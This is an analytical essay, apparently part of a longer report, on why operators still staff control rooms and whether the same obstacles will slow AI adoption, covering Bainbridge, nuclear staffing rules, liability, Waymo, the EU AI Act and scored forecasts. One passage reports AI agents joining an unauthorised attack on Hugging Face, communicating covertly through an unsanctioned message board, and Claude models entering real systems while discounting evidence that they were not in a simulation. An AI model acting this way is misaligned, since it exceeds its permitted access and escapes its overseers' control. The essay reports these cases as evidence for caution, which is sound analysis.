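Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of success at 6% if AI makes no difference and at 30% if it does, and thinks the two cases equally likely. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 30%, or 18%. Raising the 30% to 60% makes the overall chance 33%. All the inputs except the 6% are invented, but the result depends mostly on the forecaster's opinion of AI, and the old forecasts provide little evidence for or against that opinion.

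## Which obstacles kept the operators in place

AERA failed when Congress cancelled its computers, while direct digital control lost its expected savings to backup equipment. Each failure suggests a different reason why operators are still in control rooms, and any of these reasons can sound convincing by itself. A nuclear plant has both a minimum staffing rule and a reactor that is hard to run without people, so the crew in its control room cannot show which of the two keeps them there. Comparing cases is more useful, with three questions for each obstacle:

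1. Was it present where forecasts failed?
2. Was it absent, or much weaker, where operators left?
3. Did staffing fall when somebody relaxed it?

The third question comes closest to an experiment, but few of the cases provide an answer.

### The tasks that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known account of why operators are hard to remove. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible, but the operator still has to do the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". These are mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

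Operators need practice to take over from an automatic system. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and the output swings around the target. Skill fades with disuse, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may control the plant like a beginner. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs better control than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

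An operator who has not been controlling the plant also lacks an up-to-date picture of it. In manually controlled plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. AERA's designers wanted it to find conflicts at least five minutes ahead, which would have left a controller much less time to catch up.

Monitoring an automated process is also difficult. Experiments published in 1950 showed that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but someone must then notice if the alarms fail. Twenty years after Bainbridge raised this problem, FirstEnergy's alarm software froze, and an operator assured a caller that all was well because there had been no alarms.

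Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the water tank had a slowly growing leak, a controller that corrects persistent errors would keep opening the supply valve to hold the level at its setpoint. Someone watching only the level would see nothing wrong until the valve was fully open.

Bainbridge argued that the need for an operator depends on the process. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Operators can keep up their skills by controlling the plant manually for a short period each shift, or by training on a simulator.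 FirstEnergy's operators had never trained on one. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes the argument further. It objects that engineers usually treat variation in how people work as a liability to remove or control, and argues that few of their usual solutions, including procedures and automation, would work without people's ability to adapt. If so, a plant that removes its operators also loses the adaptability its automation depended on. But adaptability can do harm too, as when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency pumps. The evidence on skill is also mixed, since the operators at Yokkaichi say they learn new techniques by watching the program.

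Technical limits help explain why operators stayed. They were present where forecasts failed. Power stations lacked a satisfactory flame detector in 1961, and EDF's scheme for splitting the French grid gave false alarms. The limits were much weaker at hydroelectric stations, where closing the gates stops the machine. When engineers overcame them on ships, the engine-room watch shrank until nobody had to stand watch at night.

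### Trust and unions

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. The anecdote illustrates operators' distrust of automation, but Bainbridge doesn't name the plant or give any figures.

Bainbridge also summarised several experiments, including one reported by Ephrath in 1980 in which operators performed worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

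Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. This suggests that automation helps most when there is a lot to do. Yet Sinaiko observed in 1972 that people let a computer do most of the task assignment when the load was light, and overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. If both findings hold in control rooms, operators may override automation when it would help them most.

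Bainbridge's summaries give no participant numbers or effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much these findings matter. The findings show that a person and a computer can work badly together when there is too little trust, and the FirstEnergy case shows the danger of too much trust. But neither is evidence that distrust preserved any operator's job.

Distrust among staff usually seems to have only delayed the use of new software. The operators at Yokkaichi and the dispatchers at Alaska Airlines were uneasy about theirs at first, but both groups later used it. The public may be harder to win over. Bainbridge expected human operators to stay partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them, and Sherbrooke did turn down AECL's heating reactor. But passengers in dozens of cities now ride driverless trains, so public acceptance can change or depend on the risk.

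None of the cases shows a union keeping a control room staffed after the owner had a system that could replace the operators. American labour contracts helped to keep ship crews larger, but European seafarers' unions accepted smaller ones. Air traffic controllers' worries about their jobs did not stop AERA. Bainbridge described workers whose jobs have been reduced to monitoring and who insist on high pay as the last sign of their old status. That would reduce the savings from automation without stopping it.

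### Staffing rules

The American rule on minimum staffing at nuclear plants, section 50.54(m), at first mostly reflected a judgement that automation was not ready, rather than holding automation back. The rule followed the accident at Three Mile Island, a large majority of utilities already met the proposed numbers, and the best-known forecasts of computer-run plants came later. Once in force, however, it made no allowance for automation, so it could have kept operators in place even if the technology had become good enough to replace them.

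The NRC's new Part 53 has no equivalent of this rule. Instead, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's review, applicants can base their staffing on analysis. They propose the number, positions and qualifications of their operators. To qualify for the lightest operator requirements, a plant must meet five conditions, paraphrased here from eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

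- The plant meets its safety criteria without relying on anyone to limit the effects of an accident.
- Its risk assessment confirms this for the events analysed.
- No function needed for safety depends on human action.
- No credible human error can disable the safety features, and no equipment failure is likely to require manual operation.
- The backup layers of protection do not need any important human action.

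One member of the public asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to the ways a plant could meet the fourth condition. The NRC (2026) refused because the condition is meant to ensure "highly robust mechanisms" against human error, such as inherent features of the design. The reply includes no data on software failures, but it is the clearest available record of a regulator judging that software should not by itself qualify a plant for lighter rules.

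Some of the requirement for operators comes from Congress. The NRC points out that the Atomic Energy Act directs it to license individuals as operators. But a company may use one operator at several reactors, even at different sites. Some designers also want operators to do other jobs around the plant, so the operator might not always be in the control room to hear an alarm.

Other parts of the old rules did restrict automation directly. K&L Gates explains that the older regulations do not allow load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, while Part 53 permits it with safeguards. Computers were regulating reactor power in Canada in 1971, so American plants did not lack a way to adjust a reactor by computer.

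The NRC also estimates, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), that its proposed microreactor rule would save industry and the agency a net $3.76 billion at a 7% annual discount rate, or $11.84 billion at 3%. These figures cover the whole licensing framework, so they do not show what the staffing rules cost. No commercial microreactor is operating yet, so nobody can check whether relaxed rules lead to smaller crews.

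Regulation explains why operators stayed less well than technical limits do. Automation at refineries and steam power stations also fell short of forecasts, and Smith and the Bureau of Labor Statistics explained the slow spread of computers without blaming a staffing rule. Where operators did leave, the rules allowed it, though sometimes only afterward. IMO published safety conditions for unattended engine rooms in 1971, 13 years before the treaty rules took effect.

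The German Ship of the Future provides the best answer to the third question. Its crew was a third smaller under the German flag than under the American one, though labour contracts explain part of the difference. NuScale also won approval for a crew of three, but no plant has used that approval.

### Who pays for a mistake

Liability, the obligation to pay for harm, could keep operators in place if an owner expected to pay more for a computer's mistake than for a person's. In American air traffic control, the law may instead encourage replacing operators with computers.

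Crash victims can sue the government for a controller's negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. McAllister (2015), in *Maximizing Safety Under NextGen*, explains that the government remains immune for decisions that involve policy judgement, such as the choice of a contractor. That immunity does not cover controllers' own acts and omissions, according to vLex's *Section 10.52 Air Traffic Controller Liability* (2016).

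In two of McAllister's cases, the government was liable for what its staff told a pilot but not for missing equipment. In 1994 a court found the FAA negligent because its staff had given a pilot misleading information about the weather. In 2008 another court considered a crash that killed a family when their aircraft hit a mountain. The FAA had not installed a video map of obstructions that could have prevented the crash, but the government was not liable, partly because FAA staff were unsure whether the agency's own order required the map.

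McAllister therefore expects automation to reduce the government's liability. More accidents would come from technical failures or policy choices, and fewer from something a controller said. Pilots and airlines would bear more of the responsibility. If this is right, liability gave the FAA a reason to automate and the airlines a reason to be careful. The government could still lose a case if it broke a specific safety standard it had set for itself.

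The government may also have some protection from lawsuits when it cuts staff or contracts out their work. The New York Law Journal (2025) cites a ruling that the FAA was immune for contracting out control services to save money, even though the contractor's controller was inexperienced. In *Sexton v. United States* (2000), the government argued that immunity barred a claim that it had negligently understaffed a control tower. According to Courthouse News, a federal appeals court held that controllers at a contractor's tower are not government employees, even though the FAA extensively controls their work.

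The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets up a separate system for nuclear plants. Owners must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owners of all large American reactors share the rest up to a limit. This applies whether an operator or a computer made the mistake. The owner of the damaged plant also bears much of the loss of the plant itself, which is a strong reason to be cautious about either kind of error.

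A grid company that breaks a mandatory reliability standard can face a fine. One of those standards requires certified operators, so a company that left a required position empty would be in breach even if its software made no mistakes. Because this penalty enforces a staffing rule, it is little evidence of the effect of liability for blackouts.

There is very little evidence that liability kept operators in place. None of the accounts of AERA, NextGen, the heating reactor or the early control computers describes a decision against automation made because of liability. Liability may still have mattered, because companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice, and an owner may drop an idea before there is any project to document.

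### Wages against risk

Cost covers both the price of the automation and the losses that could follow from removing an operator. A simple calculation compares the wages with the risk. Suppose five people at $150,000 each staff one position around the clock, and a serious upset costs $100 million:

break-even added risk = yearly saving ÷ cost of an upset = $750,000 ÷ $100 million = 0.75%

The result is in percentage points. If the yearly chance of an upset is 1% with the operator and more than 1.75% without, removing the position loses money on average. If the automation costs $200,000 a year to buy and maintain, the saving falls to $550,000 and the break-even increase in risk to 0.55 percentage points.

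Whether removing an operator saves money depends heavily on how much an upset could cost. If the worst upset at a small hydroelectric station costs $500,000, removing a position that costs $750,000 a year saves money even if it causes one extra upset every year. At a plant where an upset costs $1 billion, the same position is worth keeping if it prevents more than one upset in about 1,300 years. This helps explain why owners removed operators from small stations first and why large plants kept people whose wages were a tiny part of their costs.

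Owners cannot easily find out whether removing operators adds enough risk to outweigh the saved wages. An owner with 20 plants would expect one upset in five years if each plant's yearly chance is 1%, and 1.75 upsets if removing operators raises that chance to 1.75%. But there is a 26% chance of two or more upsets in that time even without the added risk, and a 17% chance of none with it. The owner sees the saved wages in the first year but might wait decades for good evidence about the risk.

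Two owners could reasonably respond to this differently. One might keep the operator as cheap insurance, and another might take the certain saving.

The calculation also holds only if removing a person adds risk. If the computer prevents more errors than it causes, removing the position saves money no matter how much an upset costs.

Insurance also raises the break-even point. If insurers would pay $80 million of the $100 million loss, the owner risks only $20 million and breaks even at an added risk of 3.75 percentage points instead of 0.75. The owner could then profit despite accepting more added risk, unless the insurer raised the premium or insisted on an operator.

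Cost was clearly an obstacle where early forecasts failed, as with direct digital control and the slow spread of computers to small refineries. It was a weaker obstacle where operators left. Mita reported that remote control of Japanese power stations saved more than its extra equipment cost. It is harder to tell whether lower costs caused operators to leave, because computers became cheaper and more capable at the same time. However, TVA gave economic reasons for planning to convert its staffed hydroelectric stations, which is fairly direct evidence that savings drove the change.

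### Ownership and procurement

Even a profitable system may go unbuilt if the organisation that pays for it does not receive the savings. AERA's benefits exceeded its costs, but they went mostly to airlines.

Reason Foundation's *Organization and Innovation in Air Traffic Control* examines seven parts of NextGen and blames the FAA's structure for much of their delay. The agency both provides air traffic control and regulates its safety, which Reason believes has made it overcautious. The FAA has also lost good engineers and programme managers to private companies and depends on contractors it struggles to control. It answers to so many overseers in Congress and elsewhere in government that it tends to please them rather than the airlines.

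Poor procurement makes these problems worse. The FAA often has trouble deciding exactly what it needs and leaves this to contractors, who add features that raise the cost. Reason Foundation also found the agency especially resistant to changes that would disrupt its own organisation, such as remote towers, where controllers watch an airport through cameras.

Reason wants a separate air traffic corporation that charges its customers directly, borrows for large investments and has a board representing airlines, airports and employees. Reason campaigns for this kind of reform, so its choice of cases deserves some caution. But the federal auditors also criticised the FAA's plans and budgets for NextGen.

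Canada and the United Kingdom already have air traffic corporations, and human controllers still keep aircraft apart there. Their experience suggests that a different owner might buy new equipment sooner, but not that it would remove the controllers. GAO found that private hydroelectric stations cost less to run than federal ones. This is better evidence that ownership affects staffing, because the technology to operate such stations remotely already existed.

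### Ranking the obstacles

The table ranks the obstacles by the strength of the evidence that they kept people in place. A low rank can mean that an obstacle is weak or that nobody has documented its effects.

| Rank | Obstacle | Present where forecasts failed? | Weaker where operators left? | Did staffing fall when it was relaxed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical limits | Yes, in most fields | Yes | Yes, on ships |
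| 2 | Cost | Yes, especially in early projects | Yes | Probably, at hydroelectric stations |
| 3 | Regulation | Mainly in nuclear power | Yes | Probably, on ships |
| 4 | Ownership and procurement | Yes, in air traffic control | Mostly | Not tested directly |
| 5 | Trust and unions | Sometimes | Unclear | Unclear |
| 6 | Liability | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |

Cost ranks second, narrowly ahead of regulation. The ship that sailed under two flags provides a cleaner comparison for regulation than any available for cost, and someone interested only in the size of a crew could put regulation first. Cost ranks higher here because it helps to explain what happened in more industries, including some where staffing rules do not appear to have been the problem.

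The obstacles also interact, which makes the third question easy to misread. If the NRC dropped its minimum crew size for large plants, crews might stay the same size because the plants still need people in an emergency. That would not prove that the rule had never mattered, because if it stayed in place, it could become the main obstacle once somebody solved the technical problem.

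## Whether the same obstacles predict the adoption of AI

Technical limits, cost and regulation were the main reasons people stayed in control rooms. If the same obstacles slow the adoption of AI, companies should adopt it later in sectors where the obstacles are strong than in sectors where they are weak. This predicts the order of adoption but not the dates. It also assumes that AI can already do the work in every sector compared. Where it can't, a delay isn't evidence about the effect of regulation or trust.

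Adopting AI can mean using it, for instance as decision support, or giving it authority, as in closed-loop control. Use can spread quickly because one person can start alone and ignore bad advice. Before AI gets authority, an owner, often a regulator and perhaps an insurer must accept that nobody will check each decision. The obstacles should therefore matter much more to giving AI authority than to using it.

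### The argument for slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for slow adoption. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and the slower process by which people and organisations change how they work.

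In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to test. For example, a tool the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it relied partly on what doctors already knew.

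Safety concerns also delayed self-driving cars. The software improves with experience on real roads, but developers could let each version drive only a little more than the last, so development took more than two decades. By contrast, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours. Organisations are slow to change too. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners rearranged whole factories around production lines.

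The history of control rooms supports this argument better than the list of 50 applications does, because the list covers applications for judging individuals, not running machinery. Refineries, for example, were slow to install control computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe reactor control as a task where narrow automatic tools do the high-speed work and people keep overall control, which matches how nuclear plants have worked since the 1970s.

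### The replies

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to improve much faster, responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A doctor can open a chatbot today, even if their hospital spends years choosing a sepsis tool. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It attributes this to chatbots' generality, because they fit into almost any job, whereas nobody could have used an old risk-scoring program for a task its makers had not planned.

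The group also doubts that learning must be slow. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently would not need two decades. The group expects AI companies, which can use their own models without anyone's permission, to build systems capable enough to help remove the remaining obstacles, including red tape. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar possibility, in which advanced systems adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. It adds that a technology can take a long time to raise productivity and still eventually transform the economy, as electricity did.

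The examples of doctors and lawyers are about people using AI. An operator can ask a chatbot about an odd pressure reading, but the chatbot can't move a valve until the company connects it to one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that industrial uses face more barriers. Its point about aggressive users is stronger where a new company can build a rival service without persuading existing companies, as robotaxi companies did.

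Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) wrote that they expect AI to keep improving quickly, but that the speed of human and organisational change will still limit its effects. They also criticised people who treat existing institutions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans". Both camps therefore expect capable AI, but they disagree about how much a very capable system can speed up everything else.

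### Comparing sectors

The table compares six areas in 2026, except that the figures for medical imaging are from 2025. The obstacle ratings are judgements.

| Area | Obstacles | Use of AI | Authority given to AI | Fits the inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software at Anthropic | Weak | Over 90% of code | Writes code, while engineers direct and review | Yes |
| Customer service | Fairly weak | Growing | Answers some customers alone | Partly |
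| American businesses overall | Mixed | About a quarter of firms | Mostly unknown | Yes, as far as use shows |
| Medical imaging | Strong | Heavy at some hospitals | Little | Yes for authority, no for use |
| Robotaxis | Strong | 14 cities for one company | Drives with nobody at the wheel | No |
| Control rooms | Strong | Mostly advice | A few process units | Yes |

Software best fits the idea that the same obstacles predict the adoption of AI. Programmers can test code before anyone relies on it and undo most mistakes easily, and no law says how many of them must be on duty. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that figure from a securities filing by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic is an extreme case, though, since it builds the tool and has a strong incentive to use it.

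About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is over 60%. The same obstacles would predict this difference, although computing firms also have more of the work that AI does well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption by organisations at 88%. The two surveys probably cover different kinds of firms, and neither figure measures how many decisions companies have handed over to AI.

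Customer service ought to have changed faster than it did, because a wrong answer to a caller usually does little harm and few rules require a person to take the call. Yet *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) found that worldwide employment was only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots, so AI may have caused some of it. The Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its trade association. Weak obstacles were evidently not enough to cause quick job losses, perhaps because hard calls take up more of the work than outsiders assume.

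Hospitals have begun using AI in medical imaging without giving it radiologists' authority. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would soon read scans better than radiologists, and said that hospitals should stop training them. The magazine Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. One rich hospital can't represent the whole field, but something similar happened in nuclear plants, where machines took over important tasks and the crew stayed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that medical AI which matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration before hospitals use it widely.

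Control rooms fit the inference too. The FAA's SMART tool and most AI projects for grid dispatch are only advisory. The programs that run process units in Japan directly control only a few valves, with operators on duty and a conventional system to fall back on.

### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are already in service, although the obstacles alone would have suggested that they would be among the last uses of AI to arrive. A car can kill its passengers and people who never agreed to the risk, regulators can withdraw a company's permission to operate, and the streets are full of unusual situations. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was carrying the public without drivers in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within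 a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the data Waymo files with the California regulator. In September 2026 the company gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state, 50% more than a year earlier. From July to September its cars drove 33.3 million miles and had 201 collisions of any severity, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record.

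Waymo's remote staff still help the cars. In the same three months, they assisted with 161,824 stops, about one for every 25 rides. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour and each stop took two minutes of staff time (both invented figures), the staff spent about 5,400 hours helping cars that drove for 2.2 million hours, or one hour of help for roughly every 400 hours of driving. A robotaxi service is therefore not a fully automated control room, but it is closed-loop control on public roads, because the program controls braking and turning without human approval.

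Two features of the business help to explain the difference from a refinery or a nuclear plant. A driver's wages are a large part of the price of a taxi ride, as an operator's wages were at a small hydroelectric station, so the saving is large compared with the cost of most mistakes. And a fleet of cars produces evidence about safety quickly. If accidents of some kind happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is:

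chance of no accident = e^(−r × m)

The chance of seeing no accidents falls to 5% when the expected number, r × m, is 3. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Cars that were no safer would have only a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without one, and Waymo drives that far in a little over two years at its current pace in California. Minor collisions are common enough to compare every quarter. Suppose also that a type of plant has one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation. An owner of 20 plants would need 150 years without an accident to have equally strong evidence that they were safer than that. Each major software change weakens the old evidence in both cases, but the robotaxi company can collect new evidence within a reasonable time.

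Waymo could also start with a small area and expand it. In 2026 it stopped using freeways for more than two months but kept operating on other roads. A nuclear plant cannot automate only its easy days and shut down on the others.

The robotaxis show that regulation and danger to life are not enough to keep people in charge. They also weaken the case for the list of features drawn from hydroelectric stations, engine rooms and metros, since a city street is not a closed environment. The weaker inference that these obstacles slow adoption still holds, because the technology took more than 20 years to reach this point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a forecast that self-driving technology will still be limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation. That forecast could still come true, since fourteen cities are a small part of the United States,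 but the number of cities has grown despite all three barriers.

The effect on jobs is less certain. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes data showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. The timing suggests that Waymo played a part, but other changes in the market could have contributed.

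### Three ways AI could weaken the obstacles

The engineers of 1961 had to foresee every fault in a power station and write a routine for it. A general model might handle a combination of faults that nobody had listed, by reading the manuals and reasoning about the instruments as an experienced operator would. This would address the technical limit that kept most operators in their jobs.

The benefit depends on how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary conditions. Suppose a plant has 1,000 possible rare faults, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and conventional automation handles 900 of them. One of the other 100 can be expected about once a century. A general model that handles 90 of those 100 prevents about 0.009 bad events a year. But if the same model also makes the routine decisions, one every five minutes, and one in a million is harmful, it causes about 0.1 bad events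 a year, more than ten times as many as it prevents. With these invented figures, the plant should keep its conventional automation and use the general model only when that automation reaches its limits. A person who is out of practice now does that job, so the model may not have to be very good to do it better.

Proving that software is safe now takes less work. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the proof covers, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody tries. It used to require a great deal of labor. Verifying one operating-system kernel took 20 person-years, according to *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to write machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries,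 in some cases after Claude had fixed bugs.

This could reduce the cost of approving control software, but a proof covers only what the specification mentions. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Even a perfect proof of that kind would not have stopped the level controller at Texas City from acting on a false reading. These proofs also don't show that a large neural network will make good decisions. A more promising use is to verify a small program that limits what the AI may do, like the fixed rules around the valves at Yokkaichi. Engineers would then need to prove much less about the AI itself, though they would still have to choose the right limits. The NRC has already refused to accept software as a substitute for a reactor design that is safe without human action, so engineers with better proofs would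 still have to persuade it to change its position.

**Faster rule changes.** Governments can change rules quickly when they want to, as the American reactor rules of 2026 show. California approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties that August. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could speed up rule changes by helping officials, and cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. But AI did not prompt the reactor reforms, and drafting a rule is often the easy part. Public comments, tests and disagreements between interested parties take time even if AI writes the draft quickly.

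### What could make the obstacles stronger

A program can fail in ways its owner doesn't expect and can't readily explain. Epic's sepsis tool was a fairly simple example. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents took a series of actions by themselves are more worrying for control rooms, although they happened during computer security tests.

In July, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, and they are even less independent if they can communicate. Three copies voting on a decision would therefore provide much less safety than the separate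 channels that protect a reactor.

Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A control-room AI would learn largely in a simulator, so its owner would want strong evidence that it behaves as carefully in real operation. The Claude models were general-purpose agents with broad access to computers, while the Yokkaichi program controlled only two valves and could not have done anything similar. Generality might let AI handle unexpected faults, but it also gives AI more ways to cause them.

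California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, according to the Los Angeles Times. A large judgment could make other companies more cautious about giving AI authority. It would also provide some of the evidence on liability that the history of control rooms lacks.

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Such polls are a poor guide to what people will use, since Waymo's rides in California grew by half in the year before the poll. They may matter more where the public acts through politicians, as with the electricity grid, because people can decline to ride in a robotaxi but can't choose which control room runs their grid.

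### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts some of the obstacles into law by imposing its main safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. *Recital 55*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of part of the Act's explanatory text, includes in this category AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list does not include refineries, chemical plants or air traffic control, though other parts of the Act and separate aviation rules may apply to them.

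The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rule on human oversight. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or ignore or reverse its output
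- stop it safely

The company that uses the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. This seems close to an answer to Bainbridge, but it doesn't explain how somebody who rarely intervenes will keep the skill to do so. For infrastructure, the article requires neither human approval of each action nor a minimum crew, so it allows closed-loop control and probably remote supervision. A high-risk system that nobody oversees, even remotely, would be very hard to reconcile with the article.

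Under the recital, safety components are systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this definition in July 2026. Under its explanatory text, a system intended solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation has no safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose. A program that watches for dangerous water pressure would therefore be covered, but one that dispatches generators might not be if its provider described it as optimisation, even though its failure could do more harm. Regulators could dispute that description, and the courts have not yet settled the matter.

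The Omnibus also postponed the rules for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

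Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. The oversight rule is not yet binding, which removes an obstacle for control-room owners for a year, but a company that buys a system now can't be sure what it will have to prove later.

### Four forecasts

These forecasts are specific enough to score, and the chances are judgements.

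| Forecast | Chance | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's high-risk rules for critical infrastructure start to apply on 2 December 2027, without another postponement | 70% | Most of the missing standards appear by mid-2027 | The Commission proposes a further delay |
| Waymo averages more than 700,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2028 | 40% | Rides grow by at least 40% in the year to September 2027 | Another long freeway pause, or a suspended permit |
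| By the end of 2030, the NRC licenses a commercial power reactor to operate with no operator on site | 10% | A final microreactor rule in 2027, followed by an application for remote operation | Developers apply with operators on site |
| By the end of 2030, a refinery, a large nuclear plant, a national grid control room or an en route air traffic centre completes a year with nobody on duty anywhere to decide or intervene | 2% | A published trial in which software handles a start-up, a shutdown and real faults without help | A serious accident that AI in direct control causes or worsens |

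The robotaxi forecast lies between two projections. If Waymo's rides keep growing by 50% a year, they will reach about 800,000 a week by September 2028. But weekly rides in September 2026 were only 8% above their previous peak, in April, and at that rate of growth they would reach about 520,000 by September 2028.

The 2% for a fully automated control room is lower than the 6% chance that Laplace's rule gave the next such forecast of coming true. That calculation set no deadline, but here the year without operators would have to begin by January 2030. An owner would have about three years to install the system, test it and win approval, and the Yokkaichi project took half that long to automate two valves.
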